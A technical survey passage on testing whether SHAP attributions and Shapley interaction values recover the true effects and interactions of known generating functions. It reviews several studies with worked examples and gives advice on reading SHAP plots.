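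*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) runs a SHAP explainer on the process that generated its synthetic load curves to get the true SHAP values for comparison. It averages over unknown inputs by redrawing them 1,000 times from the same process.

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for the main effect of x1 in x1 + 2·x1·x2, with correlated normal inputs and an XGBoost model trained on 5,000 rows. They computed the fitted model's curve using the true probability of each leaf, which avoids the error that a finite background sample would introduce.

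### Neural networks trained on known formulas

An early experiment of this kind is by Tan and colleagues, who trained neural networks on 50,000 samples from each of two formulas. The first is additive:

F1 = 3·x1 + x2³ − π^x3 + exp(−2·x4²) + 1/(2 + |x5|) + x6·log|x6| + √(2·|x7|) + max(0, x7) + x8⁴ + 2·cos(π·x8)

The inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and two more inputs have no effect. A network with two layers of 512 units had a typical error of 0.14, and one with a single layer of eight units had an error of 0.46. An additive model trained on the same data had an error of 0.02, so the data was enough to learn the formula almost perfectly.

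The standard deviation of F1 is about 2.4, so even the small network left less than 4% of the variance unexplained. But its error of 0.46 is larger than the standard deviation of x4's main effect, 0.29. Tan and colleagues found that the small network's curves for x4 and x6 looked clearly different from the formula. The large network's curves mostly matched the formula but missed some of the more complex parts.

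They then trained an additive model to imitate each network. For the large network, the additive model's error was 0.12, slightly lower than the network's own. The sum of the network's partial dependence curves also had an error of 0.12. Since F1 has no interactions, dropping the network's interactions can only reduce the error. The rounded figures suggest that spurious interactions made up roughly a quarter of the large network's squared error. For the small network, the error stayed at 0.46, so nearly all of it came from wrong main effects, which averaging SHAP values can't correct.

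The second formula adds interactions:

F2 = F1 + x1·x2 + |x3|^(2·|x4|) + sec(x3·x5·x6)

For this function, Tan and colleagues averaged the large network's SHAP values at each value of a feature and plotted the results next to two reference curves, which they call the main effect and the total effect. Their names don't match the functional ANOVA terms. For x4, their "main effect" is the written term exp(−2·x4²). Their "total effect" also includes the average of the interaction term over x3:

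exp(−2·x4²) + 1/(2·|x4| + 1)

This is the expected output given x4, leaving out terms that don't depend on x4. Subtracting its average, 1.15, gives the functional ANOVA main effect. The difference between the written term and the true main effect matters for the test, because the written term falls by 0.86 as x4 goes from 0 to 1, while the main effect falls by 1.53.

The curves for x3, x4 and x5 looked much more like the "total effect" than the "main effect", and the averaged SHAP values came closest. With independent inputs, this is what exact attributions should do. Tan and colleagues describe the explanations as partly absorbing the interactions and conclude that nobody can say which way of allocating them is better. That is true of allocating an interaction at a single point, but the averaged curves have a definite target, the functional ANOVA main effect. The comparison was visual, so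 it gives no error for each feature.

### Friedman's function with heavy noise

Tan and colleagues had plenty of data. Spadaccini and colleagues studied a harder case, with 100 to 5,000 rows from Friedman's function, features that all had a correlation of 0.3, and noise that made up about 80% of the outcome's variance. Their method, RuleSHAP, is a Bayesian regression that combines linear terms with yes-or-no rules taken from a random forest.

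Each feature's score is the average squared distance between the fitted model's SHAP values and the true effect, divided by the variance of the true effect. A perfect model scores 0, and attributing nothing to the feature scores 1. The true effect of x4 is 10·(x4 − 0.5). Since x4 doesn't interact with any other feature, this is also its exact interventional attribution, so any score above 0 comes from the model or from estimation.

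With few rows, RuleSHAP was best at recovering linear effects and at giving unused features attributions near zero, but it missed the U-shaped effect of x3. Because that effect has no linear trend, only the rules can represent it, and the data gave too little support for them. A random forest and an earlier rule-based method, HorseRule, recovered x3 better but also attributed effects to unused features. With more data, RuleSHAP matched or beat the others on x3 too. The random forest's attributions remained poor even with large samples.

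In HorseRule, shrinkage can change the shape of an effect as well as its size. HorseRule applies one overall penalty to the linear terms and the rules, and many useless rules can drive this penalty up. The linear terms then shrink too much and rules take their place, so the model fits a straight line as a series of steps. RuleSHAP uses separate penalties and builds its rules only from what a linear model leaves unexplained.

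Spadaccini and colleagues also computed 95% intervals for individual SHAP values, using 100 datasets of each size. They compared RuleSHAP with HorseRule and with BART, a Bayesian model that adds up many trees. RuleSHAP's intervals excluded zero least often for unused features and most often for features with real effects. BART's intervals separated the two groups least well, but BART's SHAP values came from a different software package, which may explain part of the gap. RuleSHAP takes about six hours to run on 1,000 rows and almost five days on 5,000.

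### Recovering importance instead of attributions

Some recovery studies use SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020. SHAP divides a single prediction among the features, whereas SAGE applies the same Shapley formula to a model's predictive performance. The value of a coalition is how much knowing its features reduces the average prediction error, and each feature gets one number for the whole dataset. With squared error and a perfect model, the observational version of SAGE gives the Shapley effects, which are 3 and 2 for the two-feature test function.

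Errors in the model affect the two measures very differently. The table uses the earlier example, in which the model fitted to data from the two-feature test function was 0.9·x1 + 1.6·x1·x2.

| Measure | Generating function | Fitted model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of x1 at (1, 1) | 2 | 1.7 | −15% |
| SHAP value of x2 at (1, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | −20% |
| SAGE value of x1 | 3 | 2.91 | −3% |
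| SAGE value of x2 | 2 | 1.92 | −4% |

When a fitted coefficient is too small, the error in the SHAP value is proportional to the shortfall, but the increase in squared prediction error is proportional only to the shortfall squared. If a fitted model includes a small effect for a feature that the generating function doesn't use, that feature's SHAP values are positive at some points and negative at others, while its SAGE value is slightly negative because the effect makes predictions worse. Good recovery of SAGE values is therefore weak evidence that individual SHAP values are right.

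*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) used SAGE to compare six models. Two were the tabular foundation models TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3. TabPFN-3 is a newer version of the pretrained network that Olsen and Christensen used. The other four were three boosted tree models and an elastic net, which is a penalized linear regression.

They drew normal inputs and used four kinds of function: linear, threshold, nonlinear additive and pure interaction. For SAGE, they used ten features, six of which were independent of everything else and had no effect. One of the other four was a proxy, a feature that doesn't enter the function but may be correlated with one that does. Their version of SAGE is observational, so crediting a correlated proxy is correct. They calculated the true values from formulas and ran 50 simulations for each setting, with 200 or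 1,000 training rows.

The table shows the results for the pure interaction function, including settings with 50 features, which the SAGE results don't cover. Prediction error excludes the part due to noise and is given as a share of the outcome's variance.

| Model | Prediction error | Features correctly identified | Rank correlation | Error in relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.22 | 96% | 0.74 | 0.057 |
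| TabICLv2 | 0.27 | 95% | 0.72 | 0.056 |
| CatBoost | 0.40 | 95% | 0.70 | 0.059 |
| LightGBM | 0.52 | 92% | 0.68 | 0.074 |
| XGBoost | 0.55 | 89% | 0.59 | 0.084 |
| elastic net | 0.81 | 36% | −0.01 | 0.238 |

The elastic net predicted no better than a model that always predicts the average, which would have an error of about 0.8, and it identified features about as well as random guessing. CatBoost's importance values were almost as good as TabPFN-3's, although CatBoost's prediction error was much higher.

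For the linear function, all six models had nearly the same error in relative importance, between 0.044 and 0.047, even though XGBoost's prediction error was more than eight times the elastic net's. Most of this importance error probably comes from estimating SAGE from only 128 data points. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen distinguish model error from estimation error but measure only their total, and they advise caution about small differences between the better models.

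### Surrogate trees

TreeSHAP works only on trees, so to explain another kind of model, such as a neural network, users sometimes train a tree ensemble as a surrogate to predict the model's outputs, then compute SHAP values for the surrogate. Liu and colleagues mention this as a workaround for their own tree-based method, but warn that it brings back the problems of using a fitted model to learn about another function.

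If the generating function is the target, the attributions contain both the network's error and the surrogate's. The surrogate's trees also turn the network's smooth curves into steps and may add interactions that the network doesn't have. But the network can label any input without noise, so a tester can train the surrogate on additional rows that combine values from different data rows, which are the inputs the interventional value function requires.

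In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also fit trees to a black box, but they train the trees on coalitions of features instead of raw inputs. Their method, ProxySHAP, builds on Regression MSR and explains one prediction at a time. It also estimates Shapley interaction values, which extend the Shapley value to groups of features. Each sampled coalition is a row of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a feature is known, and the trees learn to predict the black box's expected output for that coalition. The correction for what the trees missed is optional.

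For the two-feature test function at (1, 1), a tree with four leaves stores the expected outputs exactly, and only two of the leaves have nonzero values. The leaf with the value 3 is reached when both features are known, so each gets 1.5. The leaf with the value 1 is reached when x1 is known and x2 is not, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets −0.5. The totals are 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, which are the exact Shapley values.

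A tree fitted to coalitions doesn't need to learn how the output varies with x1 or x2, because it describes only one point. Its stepwise predictions aren't a problem either, since each feature is either known or unknown. Any remaining error is estimation error, which the tester can reduce with more coalitions and the optional correction, but ProxySHAP can't correct errors in the model it explains.

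Thies and colleagues tested the method on 54 datasets, including tabular, image, text and graph data. Its squared error was often several orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier estimators of Shapley interactions. It was also more accurate when the model being explained was a neural network or a synthetic function instead of a tree ensemble. Tuning the trees improved accuracy substantially but took much more computation. With small and medium numbers of coalitions, a fixed configuration based on earlier tuning did about as well as the tuned trees.

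Calculating one interaction takes a single pass through the trees, and interactions between features that never appear on the same path are zero. The computation required by ProxySPEX, an earlier proxy method, can quadruple with each additional level of tree depth. Without the correction, ProxySHAP can handle more than 1,000 features.

The correction makes the estimates exact once the sample includes every coalition, but it can add more noise than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of sampled coalitions is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the highest interaction order. For three-way interactions among 50 features, that means far more than 2,500 coalitions. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the explanations.

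## Testing whether Shapley interaction values recover interactions

An ordinary Shapley attribution combines a feature's main effect with shares of its interactions. Shapley interaction values are meant to separate the two by assigning values to groups of features as well as to single features. They succeed when their order is at least as high as that of the function's interactions. Otherwise, they can show main effects and pair interactions that don't exist.

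### Values for pairs

Two features interact within a coalition S if one of them adds more, or less, once the other is known:

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The Shapley interaction index averages this difference over all coalitions that contain neither feature, with weights |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)!. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for tree ensembles, assign each pair its index and each feature its Shapley value minus half the index of every pair that includes it. Users usually call this remainder the feature's main effect. The shap package stores each pair's value as two equal halves, so a tester has to add them to get the index.

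For the two-feature test function at (1, 1), the expected outputs are 0 with nothing known, 1 with x1 known, 0 with x2 known and 3 with both known. The interaction value is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2. Subtracting half of it from each Shapley value (2 for x1 and 1 for x2) leaves 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. These three numbers equal the function's interaction and main effects, and the same calculation recovers them at the other three points.

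### Higher orders

Bordt and von Luxburg generalized SHAP interaction values to n-Shapley values, which cover all groups of up to n features. Order 1 gives ordinary Shapley values, order 2 gives SHAP interaction values, and order d gives the dividends. In going from order n − 1 to order n, each group of n features gets its Shapley interaction index. Each smaller group keeps its previous value plus a correction, which is the sum of the indices of the n-feature groups that contain it, times a Bernoulli number (−1/2 for groups of n − 1 features, 1/6 for groups of n − 2). The corrections keep the total equal to the output minus its average.

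Two other indices differ in what they do with interactions above their order:

- The Shapley-Taylor index, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal proposed in 2020, gives every group below the top order its own dividend. It splits each dividend above the top order equally among the top-order groups inside it.
- Faith-Shap, by Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, extends KernelSHAP's regression with a term for every group up to the chosen order. Interactions above that order go wherever the best fit puts them.

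### The recovery theorem

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that all three indices recover a function whose interactions involve at most n features, if the order of the index is n. All three then equal the function's dividends. The theorem holds for interventional values with any input distribution, and for observational values if the features are independent. With independent features, the dividends are the functional ANOVA components.

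For order 2, if no interaction involves more than two features, the difference that defines a pair's interaction is the same for every coalition S, so its average is the pair's dividend. Each feature's Shapley value contains half the dividend of each pair that includes it, and subtracting those halves leaves the feature's own dividend.

The independence condition for observational values is necessary. For f = x1, where x1 and x2 are ±1 and have a correlation of 0.8, the observational expected output at (1, 1) is 0.8 when only x2 is known. The interaction value is therefore 1 − 1 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.8, although the function doesn't use x2.

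According to the theorem, exact second-order values must recover the interactions in Friedman's function and the Ishigami function, because neither has interactions of more than two features. In Friedman's function at x1 = x2 = 1, these values separate the positive main effect of x1 from the interaction that makes x1's ordinary attribution negative. A test designed to show these values failing needs a function with a three-way interaction.

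### Interactions above the order of the index

The function 12·x1·x2·x3 from the KernelSHAP example is a pure three-way interaction when the inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. At (1, 1, 1), the interaction is 12 and each ordinary Shapley value is 4.

The second-order value for x1 and x2 is an average over two equally weighted cases. If x3 is unknown, all four expected outputs are zero, so the difference is 0. If x3 is known, the difference is 12. The pair therefore gets 6. Each feature belongs to two pairs, and subtracting its half of each pair's value from its Shapley value of 4 leaves a "main effect" of 4 − 3 − 3 = −2.

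| Order of the n-Shapley values | Each feature | Each pair | All three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | | |
| 2 | −2 | 6 | |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The second row has the correct total, but it wrongly shows each of the three features lowering the output individually and raising it in pairs. The leftover can also cancel out a real effect. Adding 2·x1 to the function gives x1 a main effect of 2 at this point, but its second-order value becomes 2 − 2 = 0.

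The indices distribute the excess differently. The table shows the second-order values for a single interaction worth 12, first between three features and then between four.

| Index of order 2 | Three-way: each pair | Three-way: each feature | Four-way: each pair | Four-way: each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP interaction values | 6 | −2 | 4 | −3 |
| Faith-Shap | 6 | −2 | 3.6 | −2.4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

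Only the Shapley-Taylor index correctly assigns zero to the absent main effects, but its pair values are still wrong. Its value for a single feature is just v({i}) − v(∅), which a tester can compute directly from two expected outputs.

As with ordinary attributions, averaging over many points removes the error when inputs are independent. In the three-way function, the main effect assigned to x1 is −2 when the product of the inputs is 1, and 2 when the product is −1, so its average over x2 and x3 is zero. Averaging a pair's value over all other features also gives the pair's true interaction.

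Bordt and von Luxburg show the same scatter in a nearest-neighbor classifier that predicts income from census data with ten features. At order 1, the values for age are spread around a curve because they also depend on the person's other features. The spread shrinks at orders 2 and 4, and at order 10 the values lie on a single curve. The values at two orders differ only if the function has interactions above the lower order, so a tester can raise the order by one and check whether the existing values change.

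Recovering higher-order interactions requires more precise estimates of the function's expected outputs. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, whose output alternates between 0 and 1 like the squares of a k-dimensional board. Each function is a pure interaction of k features. They estimated the Shapley interaction values from samples of 100 to 1,000,000 rows. Small samples produced lower-order effects that the function doesn't have. With enough rows, these effects disappeared for three dimensions. For seven dimensions, the interaction was detectable, but the estimate of its size remained imprecise.

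### Finding the interacting pairs

Oh's comparison of known functions with fitted models also tested whether second-order values identify the right pairs. Seven of the functions contained interactions:

- one interacting pair
- one pair with a negative coefficient
- two pairs
- an exclusive-or of two features
- a product of three features
- a pair that interacts only when a third feature exceeds 0.5
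- one pair, with a correlation between one of its features and another input

Each function had eight inputs between 0 and 1, which make 28 pairs. Oh explained 20 predictions and repeated everything with five random seeds. If a function had k interacting pairs, the score was the fraction of those pairs that ranked among the k pairs with the largest absolute Shapley interaction values.

| Function explained | Second-order n-Shapley values | TreeSHAP interaction values | H-statistic |
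|---|---|---|---|
| known function | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| XGBoost | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| neural network | 0.95 | | 0.15 |

The last column gives one ranking per model, while the other two average the scores of separate rankings for each prediction. When Oh averaged the Shapley interaction values over predictions before ranking, the true pairs ranked first in every case, so the errors for single predictions mostly cancel out.

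For known functions with a simple formula for the interaction, the second-order values were also close to the exact interaction, with a correlation of 0.98 and the correct sign 98% of the time. Oh evaluated all 256 coalitions, so the remaining error came from the background sample of 100 rows. On a fitted random forest with two interacting pairs, drawing new background rows also changed the values of the true pairs, by 31% on average (standard deviation relative to the mean).

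TreeSHAP still recovered most of the interacting pairs as the number of features grew. When Oh included five interacting pairs among 10 to 100 features, TreeSHAP's five top-ranked pairs contained 80% to 84% of them. With 200 features, the share was 74%.

The three-feature product is an easier test than it looks. Because the inputs average 0.5, 10·x1·x2·x3 has real pair interactions, and the three-way interaction accounts for only 2.7% of the variance. The exact second-order value for x1 and x2 is

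5(x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5) · [1 + (x3 − 0.5)]

The first part is the true pair interaction. The part in square brackets comes from the three-way interaction and always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the value has the right sign and roughly the right size. If the inputs averaged zero, as in the example worth 12, the same formula would have no pair interactions.

### Why the H-statistic fell

The H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu proposed in 2008, measures how much of the joint effect of two features is interaction. It takes the partial dependence of the output on both features and computes the share of its variance that the two single-feature curves leave unexplained. With independent inputs, the squared statistic is

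H² = σ²₁₂ / (σ²₁ + σ²₂ + σ²₁₂)

where σ²₁ and σ²₂ are the variances of the main effects and σ²₁₂ is that of the interaction. For the two-feature test function it is 4/5, or 0.8.

One likely reason H² does poorly on XGBoost and neural networks is that it is a ratio. In Oh's function x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4, the features x3 and x4 have strong main effects, so their H² is only 0.14. If a fitted model gives two unused features main effects with variances of 0.0001 each and an interaction with a variance of 0.0002, their H² is 0.5, which ranks this error above the real interaction. Shapley interaction values are in the units of the output, so the same error would rank near the bottom.

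### Substitution and gating

Finding an interacting pair does not show how the two features interact. Oh compares the OR and AND rules, using inputs that are each equally likely to be high or low. Under OR, when both inputs are high, either one alone would make the output high, so they substitute for each other. Under AND, a low x2 blocks a high x1, which Oh calls gating.

| | OR, both inputs high | AND, x1 high and x2 low |
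|---|---|---|
| expected output, nothing known | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| x1 known | 1 | 0.5 |
| x2 known | 1 | 0 |
| both known | 1 | 0 |
| main effect of x1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| interaction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| main effect of x2 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The main effect of x1 and the interaction are the same in both columns, so we can't tell from them whether x2 replaces x1 or blocks it. We can tell from the main effect of x2, which has the same sign as that of x1 in the OR case and the opposite sign in the AND case.

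Oh confirmed this on fitted models by using the values to classify how a feature acts. A rule that used only the feature's own value and its pair value correctly identified amplified, reversed and standalone effects at least 99% of the time, but substitution and gating 0% of the time. Guessing at random between those two would have been right about half the time, so the zero partly reflects how the rule assigned labels. Adding the summed attributions of all other features raised the overall accuracy of second-order n-Shapley values from about 50% to between 88% and 91%.

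The result was similar for random forests trained on four real datasets, where Oh used his own method's labels as the reference. A classifier distinguished substitution from gating 66% of the time when given a feature's SHAP value, main effect and total interaction, and 96% of the time when also given the other features' attributions. The full set of Shapley values therefore contains the information needed to distinguish them, which a pair's interaction value alone lacks.

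### When the truth is a Boolean term

*Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (Vuk, Ihlo and Behr, 2026) seems to contradict Oh's results. In its tests on random forests, the ten highest-ranked TreeSHAP interactions included all the target interactions less than 1% of the time in 39 of 48 settings, and at most 21% of the time in any setting.

Each simulated outcome was the sum of one or two Boolean terms plus noise. A term equaled 1 if two, three or four particular features all lay below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The thresholds were set so that each term equaled 1 half the time. There were 20 independent features and 1,000 or 10,000 training rows. For each test point, the true interactions were the full sets of features in the terms that equaled 1.

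These sets are written terms, not functional ANOVA interactions. Averaging and subtracting shows how a true term's departure from its average, which is 0.5, divides into components:

| Features in the term | Each main effect | Each pair | Each set of three | Set of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.207 | 0.086 | | |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.034 | 0.009 | |
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.0006 |

The full set always has the smallest component. For a term with four features, the four main effects and six pairs fill the top ten. Without main effects, the six pairs and four sets of three fill it. The full set would therefore never make the top ten, even with exact values for the true function. As expected, TreeSHAP's rates for these terms were 0.02% or less.

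With a single three-feature term, the full set of three features has the seventh-largest component, so exact values would put it in the top ten. But that component is only 0.009, and the false interactions in a fitted forest can easily be larger. As the noise decreased, the rate rose from 1% to 15% with 1,000 rows and from 3% to 21% with 10,000 rows.

The results for pairs are harder to explain. A true pair has an interaction of 0.086, and exact values would place it in the top ten. Choosing ten of the 190 pairs at random would include it 5% of the time, yet TreeSHAP's rate for a single pair was at most 0.8%. This suggests that pairs were ranked together with sets of other sizes, since Vuk and colleagues included candidates with up to one more feature than the true terms. There are 1,140 sets of three features, and small errors in many of their values could push a pair out of the top ten.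 Noise probably contributed too, since the variance of Vuk and colleagues' signal was between half and five times that of the noise, compared with about 550 times in Oh's function with one pair.

Oh asked which of 28 pairs interact in the functional ANOVA sense, using nearly noiseless data. Vuk and colleagues asked which complete rule applied to a case, using noisy data and far more candidates. Their result is good evidence that a ranking of Shapley interaction values doesn't reveal the rules behind an outcome, but weak evidence that the values are wrong.

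Vuk and colleagues defend their definition by noting that interactions in the usual sense depend on the scale of the output. For example, taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. Boolean terms also show which rule applies to a particular patient. But their framework writes the OR rule as 1 minus a term that is true when both inputs are low. When both are high, that term is false, so the framework counts no interaction as relevant, although the functional ANOVA interaction is −0.25.

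Vuk and colleagues' own method, LocalLSSFind, counts how often features appear together, both on the paths that a case takes through the trees and in the forest as a whole. It ignores the size of an effect once a split passes a minimum threshold. With a single term, a score based on these counts ranked the term's full set of features in the top ten at least 99.9% of the time. With two terms of four features, the rate fell to between 7% and 26% for 1,000 rows and between 59% and 79% for 10,000. They prove that the method finds the true terms as the data grow if the features are independent and the terms share no features, and their simulations met both assumptions.

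### A factorial design with five inputs

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares Shapley interaction estimators with a method based on functional ANOVA. The method, also called ORACLE, divides each feature's range into bins and fits a regression with a table of values for each feature and each pair of features. It then centers the tables so that their rows and columns average zero, much like purification.

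One test used a classical experimental design with five inputs, each +1 or −1, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The generating function was a sum of main effects and pair interactions, a few of them large. Kim and colleagues trained two small neural networks on this function and treated the networks' functional ANOVA interactions as the truth. The test therefore measures how well a method explains a fitted model rather than how well it recovers the generating function.

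| Method | Ranking of pairs | Agreement in size | Hotspot overlap | Transfer to the other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | 1.0000 | 0.643 | 0 | 0.998 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.8868 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.938 |
| SHAP-IQ | 0.9981 | 0.045 | 0.133 | 0.934 |
| SVARM-IQ | 0.9472 | 0.042 | 0.112 | 0.967 |
| KernelSHAP-style regression | 0.9996 | 0.066 | 0.150 | 0.999 |
| DeepSHAP-style method | 0.8688 | 0.034 | 0.140 | 0.929 |

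The first and last scores give most weight to the top-ranked pairs, and a perfect score is 1. Lin's concordance coefficient measures agreement in size and is 1 only if the estimated strengths equal the true ones. SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ estimate Shapley interactions by sampling coalitions.

ORACLE's perfect ranking was almost guaranteed. The true interactions are defined by functional ANOVA, which ORACLE also fits, and Kim and colleagues prove that with two bins per input ORACLE recovers a function of this form exactly. By the recovery theorem, exact second-order Shapley values would also recover it. For independent ±1 inputs, the Shapley value for a pair is the pair's coefficient times the product of the two inputs, so its magnitude is the same at every point and ranks the pairs correctly.

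If the networks learned the function well, the lower scores of the Shapley methods must come largely from estimation or from how the test scaled and combined their values. These methods all used a fixed sampling budget, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other sampling schemes or background data might narrow the gap. Sampling isn't necessary for this design, because running the network once on each of the 32 combinations provides every expected output that an exact calculation needs. The differences in ranking are also uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals of all five Shapley methods extend to 1.

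The other columns are even weaker evidence about the indices. ORACLE's score for agreement in size is 0.643, whereas recovering the strengths exactly would give 1. The hotspot score compares the tenth of each interaction map that has the largest absolute values. Kim and colleagues attribute ORACLE's score of zero to true interactions that are concentrated at a few points. But an interaction of the form γ·x1·x2 has the same absolute value at all four combinations of its inputs, so it has no hotspot.

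ORACLE also ranked pairs best on two other regression datasets, with scores of 0.91 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.80 and 0.94 for the Shapley methods. The definition of the true components may matter more on these datasets, because Kim and colleagues use conditional expectations, which correspond to the observational value function. If the inputs are correlated, even exact interventional values would not match those components.

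When the inputs were features extracted from an image network and a language network, the Shapley methods instead scored higher than ORACLE. ORACLE scored 0.72 on the image features and 0.81 on the language features, while the Shapley methods scored 0.82 to 0.93 and 0.86 to 0.96. Functional ANOVA still defined the true interactions, but Kim and colleagues suggest that ORACLE's bins were too coarse for the way these networks combine such features.

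## Reading attributions as effects in practice

Most people see Shapley values in one of three displays: the attributions for a single prediction, a bar chart that ranks the features, or a scatter plot of one feature's attributions against its values. If the function is additive, reading any of these as effects is correct. For other functions, each display can mislead, but a simple check usually reveals the problem.

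### Attributions for one prediction

An attribution of 1 for x2 does not show that x2 raised the output by 1 or that changing x2 would take that amount away. Sarpong and Commey found a more specific version of this mistake in published papers, the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. This is wrong even for a linear model. In the earlier linear example with a coefficient of 2, the attribution was 4, but raising the feature by one unit raises the output by only 2.

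For an additive function, a feature's attribution is its main effect at its current value, so changing only that feature changes the output and the attribution by the same amount. One can check this by changing the feature, rerunning the function and recomputing the attribution. In the two-feature test function at (1, 1), however, changing x2 to −1 lowers the output by 4 but the attribution of x2 by only 2. The attribution of x1 falls by the other 2, although x1 hasn't changed.

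If the attributions are exact, such a difference means that the feature interacts with at least one other feature. Agreement at one point is weaker evidence of no interaction, because interactions can cancel out. The check should therefore cover several rows and values. Two features with equal attributions can also act differently. Oh found that 45% to 57% of feature pairs with nearly equal SHAP values acted differently.

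### Bar charts of average absolute values

The usual summary of attributions across a dataset is a bar chart of each feature's average absolute attribution. People tend to read a longer bar as a stronger effect. This is right for an additive function, because each bar is the average size of that feature's main effect. In the test function, both bars have a length of 1, although x2 has no main effect.

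If the inputs are independent, averaging a feature's attributions at each of its values gives its main effect. The average absolute size of that main effect can then be added to the chart as a second bar for each feature. For the test function, the second bars are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. They show that x2's attributions come entirely from the interaction, but they don't reveal that x1's attributions contain the other half of it. The two bars for x1 are equal because its attributions never change sign at a given value of x1. Average squares show the interaction in both features' attributions. They are 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, compared with 1 and 0 for the main effects, so interactions account for 50% of the variance of x1's attributions and all of the variance of x2's.

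An ordinary SHAP chart gives each feature a single bar. Hiabu and colleagues instead draw separate bars for main effects and for interactions of each order. In their model of bicycle rentals, the hour and the temperature had both main effects and interactions, while the working-day indicator had interactions but no main effect.

In *CLE-SH*, Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) reviewed recent papers that used SHAP and found that many picked a few "important" features subjectively and judged the plots by eye. Their software adds statistical tests, which can show that an attribution is reliably different from zero but not that it reflects a main effect. For example, the attributions of x2 in the test function would pass these tests with enough rows.

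### Dependence plots

A dependence plot has one point per row of data, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. For x1 in the test function, the points lie at these heights:

| | x2 = 1 | x2 = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 = −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

At x1 = 1, the points lie at 2 and 0, and their average is the main effect, 1. The points differ from this average by 1 and −1, which are half of the interaction's values, 2 and −2. In the plot for x2, the points lie at 1 and −1 at each value of x2. Readers can correctly conclude that x2 has no main effect only if they look at the average of these points, which is zero at both values.

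In a plot of a feature's attributions against its values, each point shows the feature's effect in that row if all the points lie on a single curve, as they do for an additive function. If they don't, and the inputs are independent, only the average attribution at each value gives the main effect. To check the average, one can draw the partial dependence curve, minus the constant, on the same plot. A gap between the average and the curve indicates estimation error or correlated inputs.

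Coloring the points by a second feature can show where the spread comes from, but the slopes of the colored lines can be mistaken for the function's true slopes. Coloring by x2 separates the points for x1 into two lines, one with a slope of 2 and one that is flat. These lines include only half of the interaction, so recovering the true slopes requires doubling each line's distance from the average line, which has a slope of 1. The slopes of 2 and 0 then become 3 and −1. When x2 is −1, raising x1 from −1 to 1 therefore lowers the output by 2, even though the colored line is flat.

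In Hiabu and colleagues' bicycle data, the SHAP values for a given hour also varied widely. Their decomposition showed that people rented more bicycles in the morning on working days, and fewer at night and around noon. It also showed a three-way interaction, in which temperature changed the hourly pattern more on non-working days. Coloring by one feature at a time wouldn't separate this interaction from the two-way ones.

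### When the spread is an error

Estimation can also cause vertical spread. If KernelSHAP uses too few coalitions, interactions among other features can affect the estimated attributions of a feature that has none. Drawing a new background sample for every row also shifts each point by a different amount. The points for the term 10·x4 in Friedman's function would then scatter around the true line instead of all shifting together.

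One can measure this noise by explaining the same rows several times with new random seeds and background samples. Suppose the attributions at one feature value have a standard deviation of 1.25, and repeated explanations of the same row have a standard deviation of 0.75. Since variances add, the spread left after removing the noise has a standard deviation of √(1.25² − 0.75²) = 1.

Repeated runs don't reveal errors that are the same every time. In the earlier example with the function 12·x1·x2·x3 and six inputs, KernelSHAP with 12 coalitions always gives the unused feature x4 an attribution of −1 or 1. The dependence plot for x4 would show two stable bands that look like an interaction, and only using more coalitions would remove them.

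With continuous features, bin width matters too. If one groups the values of x4 in Friedman's function into bins of width 0.1, the attributions within a bin differ by up to 1 because of the main effect alone. Measuring the spread around a smooth curve avoids this.

### How people read SHAP output

Kumar and colleagues point out that no standard procedure turns Shapley values into statements about a model's behavior, so developers rely on their own idea of what the values mean. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how well this works by comparing SHAP explanations of a boosted tree model with the plots of a generalized additive model (GAM), which show one curve per feature.

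First, they watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted incomes from census data. Six used the GAM and five used SHAP. The researchers planted or asked about six common problems. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for 10% of the people with high incomes, which made predictions jump at that age. They also included education twice in different forms. Four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age and three noticed the duplicate. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

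Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Each saw output from one tool, and about half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. GAM users answered more questions about the plots correctly, felt more confident that they understood the plots and reported less mental effort. The rearranged plots made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but didn't significantly change how ready they thought it was for use.

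This is good evidence that experienced users misread SHAP plots and trust them too much. It is only indirect evidence about interactions, because the scored questions asked what the plots displayed, such as which feature ranked third. The tools also explained different models, although the two models were about equally accurate.

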